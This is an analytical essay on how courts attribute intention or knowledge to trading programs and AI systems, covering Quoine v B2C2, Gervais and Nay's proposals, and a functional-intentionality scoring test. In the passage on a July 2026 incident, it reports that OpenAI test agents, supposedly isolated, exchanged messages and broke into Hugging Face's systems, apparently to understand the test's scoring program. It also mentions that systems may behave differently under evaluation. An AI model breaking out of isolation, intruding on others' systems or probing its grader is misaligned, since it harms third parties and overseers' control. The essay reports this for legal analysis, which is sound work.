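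Quoine wanted the court to decide what B2C2 knew by imagining the two sides meeting on the floor of an exchange that night. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought this wholly artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade by computer. He thought that if the intention behind a machine's operation matters, it is the user's intention for a kitchen blender, since the user puts in the ingredients and starts it, but the programmer's for trading software, since the programmer, not whoever turns it on, made it work as it does.

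The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, at least for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The majority added that what a programmer learns later, up to the moment of the contract, also counts. Otherwise, someone who learned of a mistake could leave the program running to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a person making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They concluded that he was not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought sales at that price were unlikely. He would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events to have the necessary knowledge.

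The majority had another reason for rejecting the defence. Both programs had worked as their designers meant them to, so the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate and not about a term of the contract.

Looking to the programmer makes sense for software like B2C2's. Boonen had typed in the fallback price, and the reasons for it were his. The judges did not have to consider whether the program had reasons or knowledge of its own.

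### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that the majority's test left out the circumstances in which the programs made the contracts. Boonen could pass it simply because he had not thought in advance about how such a sale might happen. Mance, who wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the programs were doing. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Since B2C2 recognised the error immediately and nobody suggested that reversing the trades would harm anyone, Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel them.

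The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the event. If anything, his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit such an error. They also pointed out that the traders had agreed to let programs make their contracts without reserving a right to review the results.

Mance's test has the advantage of not depending on how far ahead a programmer thought. But he too looked for the knowledge in a human being, because he assumed that computers cannot be conscious of the circumstances that would reveal a mistake. That is not obviously true in the access sense of consciousness. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and a program that compared its own prices with those elsewhere could have detected the anomaly and stopped trading. Neither side's approach settles whether the program's information should then count as B2C2's knowledge.

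### When no programmer chose the act

Thorley expected the law to change as computers replaced human actions, particularly if a program used artificial intelligence and could be said to have "a mind of its own". The appeal judges also tied their approach to deterministic programs, which they said do just what a programmer has told them to do. However, a language model that always picks the most probable token is deterministic in their sense but doesn't fit that description, because no programmer chose its answers. A court that asks why the programmer wanted a particular answer may find no reason.

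In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

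METR was describing the intention with which the agents acted, which required no view about consciousness. Its conclusion is still an inference, because an agent's stated reasons can be wrong, as when Claude invented a reason for having said "bread". On the causal definition of intention, it would help to know whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had already understood the scoring program.

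The Singapore rule concerns mistakes in contracts and wouldn't govern a break-in, but a court could take the same approach and ask what the programmers knew. If no engineer at OpenAI foresaw the attack, the court would have no knowledge to attribute to the company. Counting what the engineers learned up to the time of the attack wouldn't change this. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ended on 13 July and the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The court would then be unable to attribute the agents' apparent motive to anyone it could hold responsible.

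### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid this difficulty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) by treating AI programs as agents that have no intentions but can still put people at risk. According to Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Ayres and Balkin describe two basic strategies for such agents. The law can ascribe an intention to the agent, whatever is going on inside it, or it can hold those responsible for the agent to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

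A court applying the standard of reasonableness to the Hugging Face attack would ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested such agents as OpenAI did, with the same safeguards. The agents' motive would matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. This approach is practical because people can investigate a company's precautions without first agreeing on a theory of mind.

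The success of Ayres and Balkin's standards wouldn't show that AI systems have no intentions, because the standards would be just as suitable if AI agents did intend things. Employers are liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, and employees certainly have intentions. Owners are also legally responsible for harm done by animals they know to be dangerous, regardless of what the animal intended, even though a dog can set out to bite someone.

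### Intention for particular legal purposes

Gervais and Nay want courts to be able to attribute intention to an AI system's conduct without treating the system as a person or deciding whether it is conscious. They argue that intent in law has always been a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes on electronic contracts similarly allow a program to bind the people who deploy it, even if nobody reviews the transaction.

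Gervais and Nay therefore separate the question of a system's legal status from that of attribution. A court might treat a program's conduct as intentional in a contract case but not in a criminal one, and people or companies would remain responsible in both. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors: how much initiative the system shows, whether it persists with a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed.

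Of Gervais and Nay's factors, only initiative and persistence help much in judging whether a system intends anything. A chatbot is no closer to having an intention if its users are children or its developers can't explain its answers. Those are good reasons to hold a company responsible for its chatbot. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their factors do not establish intent as a metaphysical fact.

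They also report two experiments of their own. In one, an AI agent had to build a working server while the researchers' software introduced obstacles such as missing components and permission errors. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions, and every pair reached an agreement. The results are evidence of goal direction and, in the server task, of some persistence. But the tasks were short, someone else had supplied the goals, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

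Legal intent can also be broader than the intention that philosophers discuss. Someone has direct intent when an outcome is their purpose, and indirect intent when they only know that their actions are practically certain to cause it. The American Model Penal Code separates purpose from knowledge, but American tort law, which covers claims for injuries, can treat knowing that harm is substantially certain as intending it. A tort court could therefore find that the man who pumped poisoned water into the house intended the deaths, though on Anscombe's account he did not. If a court says that an AI system or its developer "intended" a harm, we need to know which kind of intent it means.

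The distinction matters in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Gervais and Nay use as their main example. A 14-year-old boy formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot and later took his own life. According to the complaint, the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. The court declined to treat the case as only about protected speech and focused on how the companies had designed the chatbot and what they could have foreseen.

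The claim was that the developers had deliberately built a system to hold users' attention and simulate concern, and should have foreseen the danger to vulnerable users. It did not allege that the chatbot or its developers meant to harm the boy. The intention in question is thus a human intention to design a system in a certain way. Even foreseeing a risk is not indirect intent unless the harm was practically certain. The ruling also came before any trial. The court had only to decide whether the claims could go ahead, so it established neither the facts nor liability. Gervais and Nay themselves warn against reading too much into the ruling.

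They are more cautious about criminal law. They reject convicting an AI system, because punishment makes sense only for something that can deserve blame. (Someone who thinks moral agency is possible without consciousness might question whether this rules out every machine.) They would instead ask whether the people who released a system consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk. A company that refused to test a system's behaviour might not be able to plead ignorance. The Hugging Face attack complicates this because it happened during a test: testing may be part of taking care, but with sufficiently capable agents it can also create the risk.

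### Measuring functional intentionality

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) want developers and regulators to assess systems before anything goes wrong. They define functional intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, not as consciousness or legal personhood. Despite the name, it is closer to intention than to aboutness. Their proposed test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

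- **Purpose:** its behaviour is organised around a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the later consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts actions itself, beyond following prompts.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to its objective over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its means fit its ends from one step to the next.

The overall score is the average of the five, which places the system on one of five levels. A score below 1 gives level 0, and a score of at least 3.6 gives level 4. Systems at higher levels need closer supervision or limits on what they can do. Developers could lower a system's score by giving it less memory, restricting its planning or requiring approval for certain actions, which is why Chiappetta and Mahari call intentionality a design decision.

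Chiappetta and Mahari's test is so far only a proposal, and they say it is "not a validated benchmark". They have not shown that different people would give a system the same scores, and they describe the thresholds as provisional. They also warn that a system might behave differently during an evaluation. Their worked example, a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, is hypothetical. They give it a score of about 3.0, which puts it on level 3, but one point less on a single dimension would lower the average to 2.8 and put it on level 2.

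Averaging also hides differences that matter to the dispute about intention. A system with 0 points on temporal commitment and 4 on everything else would score 16/5 = 3.2 and reach level 3. On Bratman's theory, it would lack a central feature of intentions for the future. Foresight raises the score even though people foresee many things they don't intend. Counting volition is questionable too, because an employee who does exactly what her manager asks still acts intentionally. These choices may suit a measure of how much supervision a system needs. The score would need a separate defence as a measure of intention, and it would in any case be the same for Anna and her zombie duplicate.

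### What courts discover and what they stipulate

Gervais and Nay rely heavily on the fact that courts infer intent from conduct. But conduct can be evidence of intent without being the same thing, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection. One of the cases they cite, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), illustrates the difference. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken spent bomb casings from a government bombing range and said he thought they were abandoned. He might have acted in exactly the same way if he had known that the government still wanted them. What he believed mattered to his guilt, and his conduct was only evidence of that belief.

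In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, the seller's private intention made no difference. The court could have accepted that he was joking and still enforced the sale. Courts therefore sometimes try to discover an intention and sometimes count certain conduct as one, whatever the person had in mind. A ruling of the second kind is no evidence that a machine really intends anything, just as the ruling against Zehmer was no evidence that he really meant to sell. To discover whether a machine intended something, a judge would need some view of what intentions are. Experiments on the system's goals and internal states could be relevant, but the judge would still face the disagreement between functionalists and people who think intention requires experience.

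Companies seem to offer a better precedent. A company has no brain, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require knowledge or intent. They usually attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, and sometimes combine what several employees know. Suppose one clerk at a bank knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 in the morning, another knows that he withdrew $6,000 in the afternoon, and a third knows that the bank must report withdrawals of more than $10,000 a day. A court might find that the bank knew it had to file a report, although none of the clerks did.

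Gervais and Nay call this kind of attribution an explicit legal fiction, justified by the need to hold powerful organisations to account. If they are right, it reflects that need and not what companies are like. Others, such as Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), take corporate intentions more literally and argue that some organisations are real agents with attitudes of their own. That view would help the case for machine intention, since few people think that a company feels anything. But companies have normally acted through conscious employees and directors, so a critic can say that a company's intentions depend on theirs. The experiments on human action have the same limitation, because every participant was conscious.

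A company run by software would lack even this connection. Gervais and Nay write that the law of several American states already allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company deceived a customer, there might be no employee whose state of mind a court could attribute to the company. The court could look to the programmer, as the judges did in Singapore, or to whoever set the company up. It could also treat the system's stored information and plans as the company's knowledge and intent. Judges could have good practical reasons to do this even if the system intended nothing.
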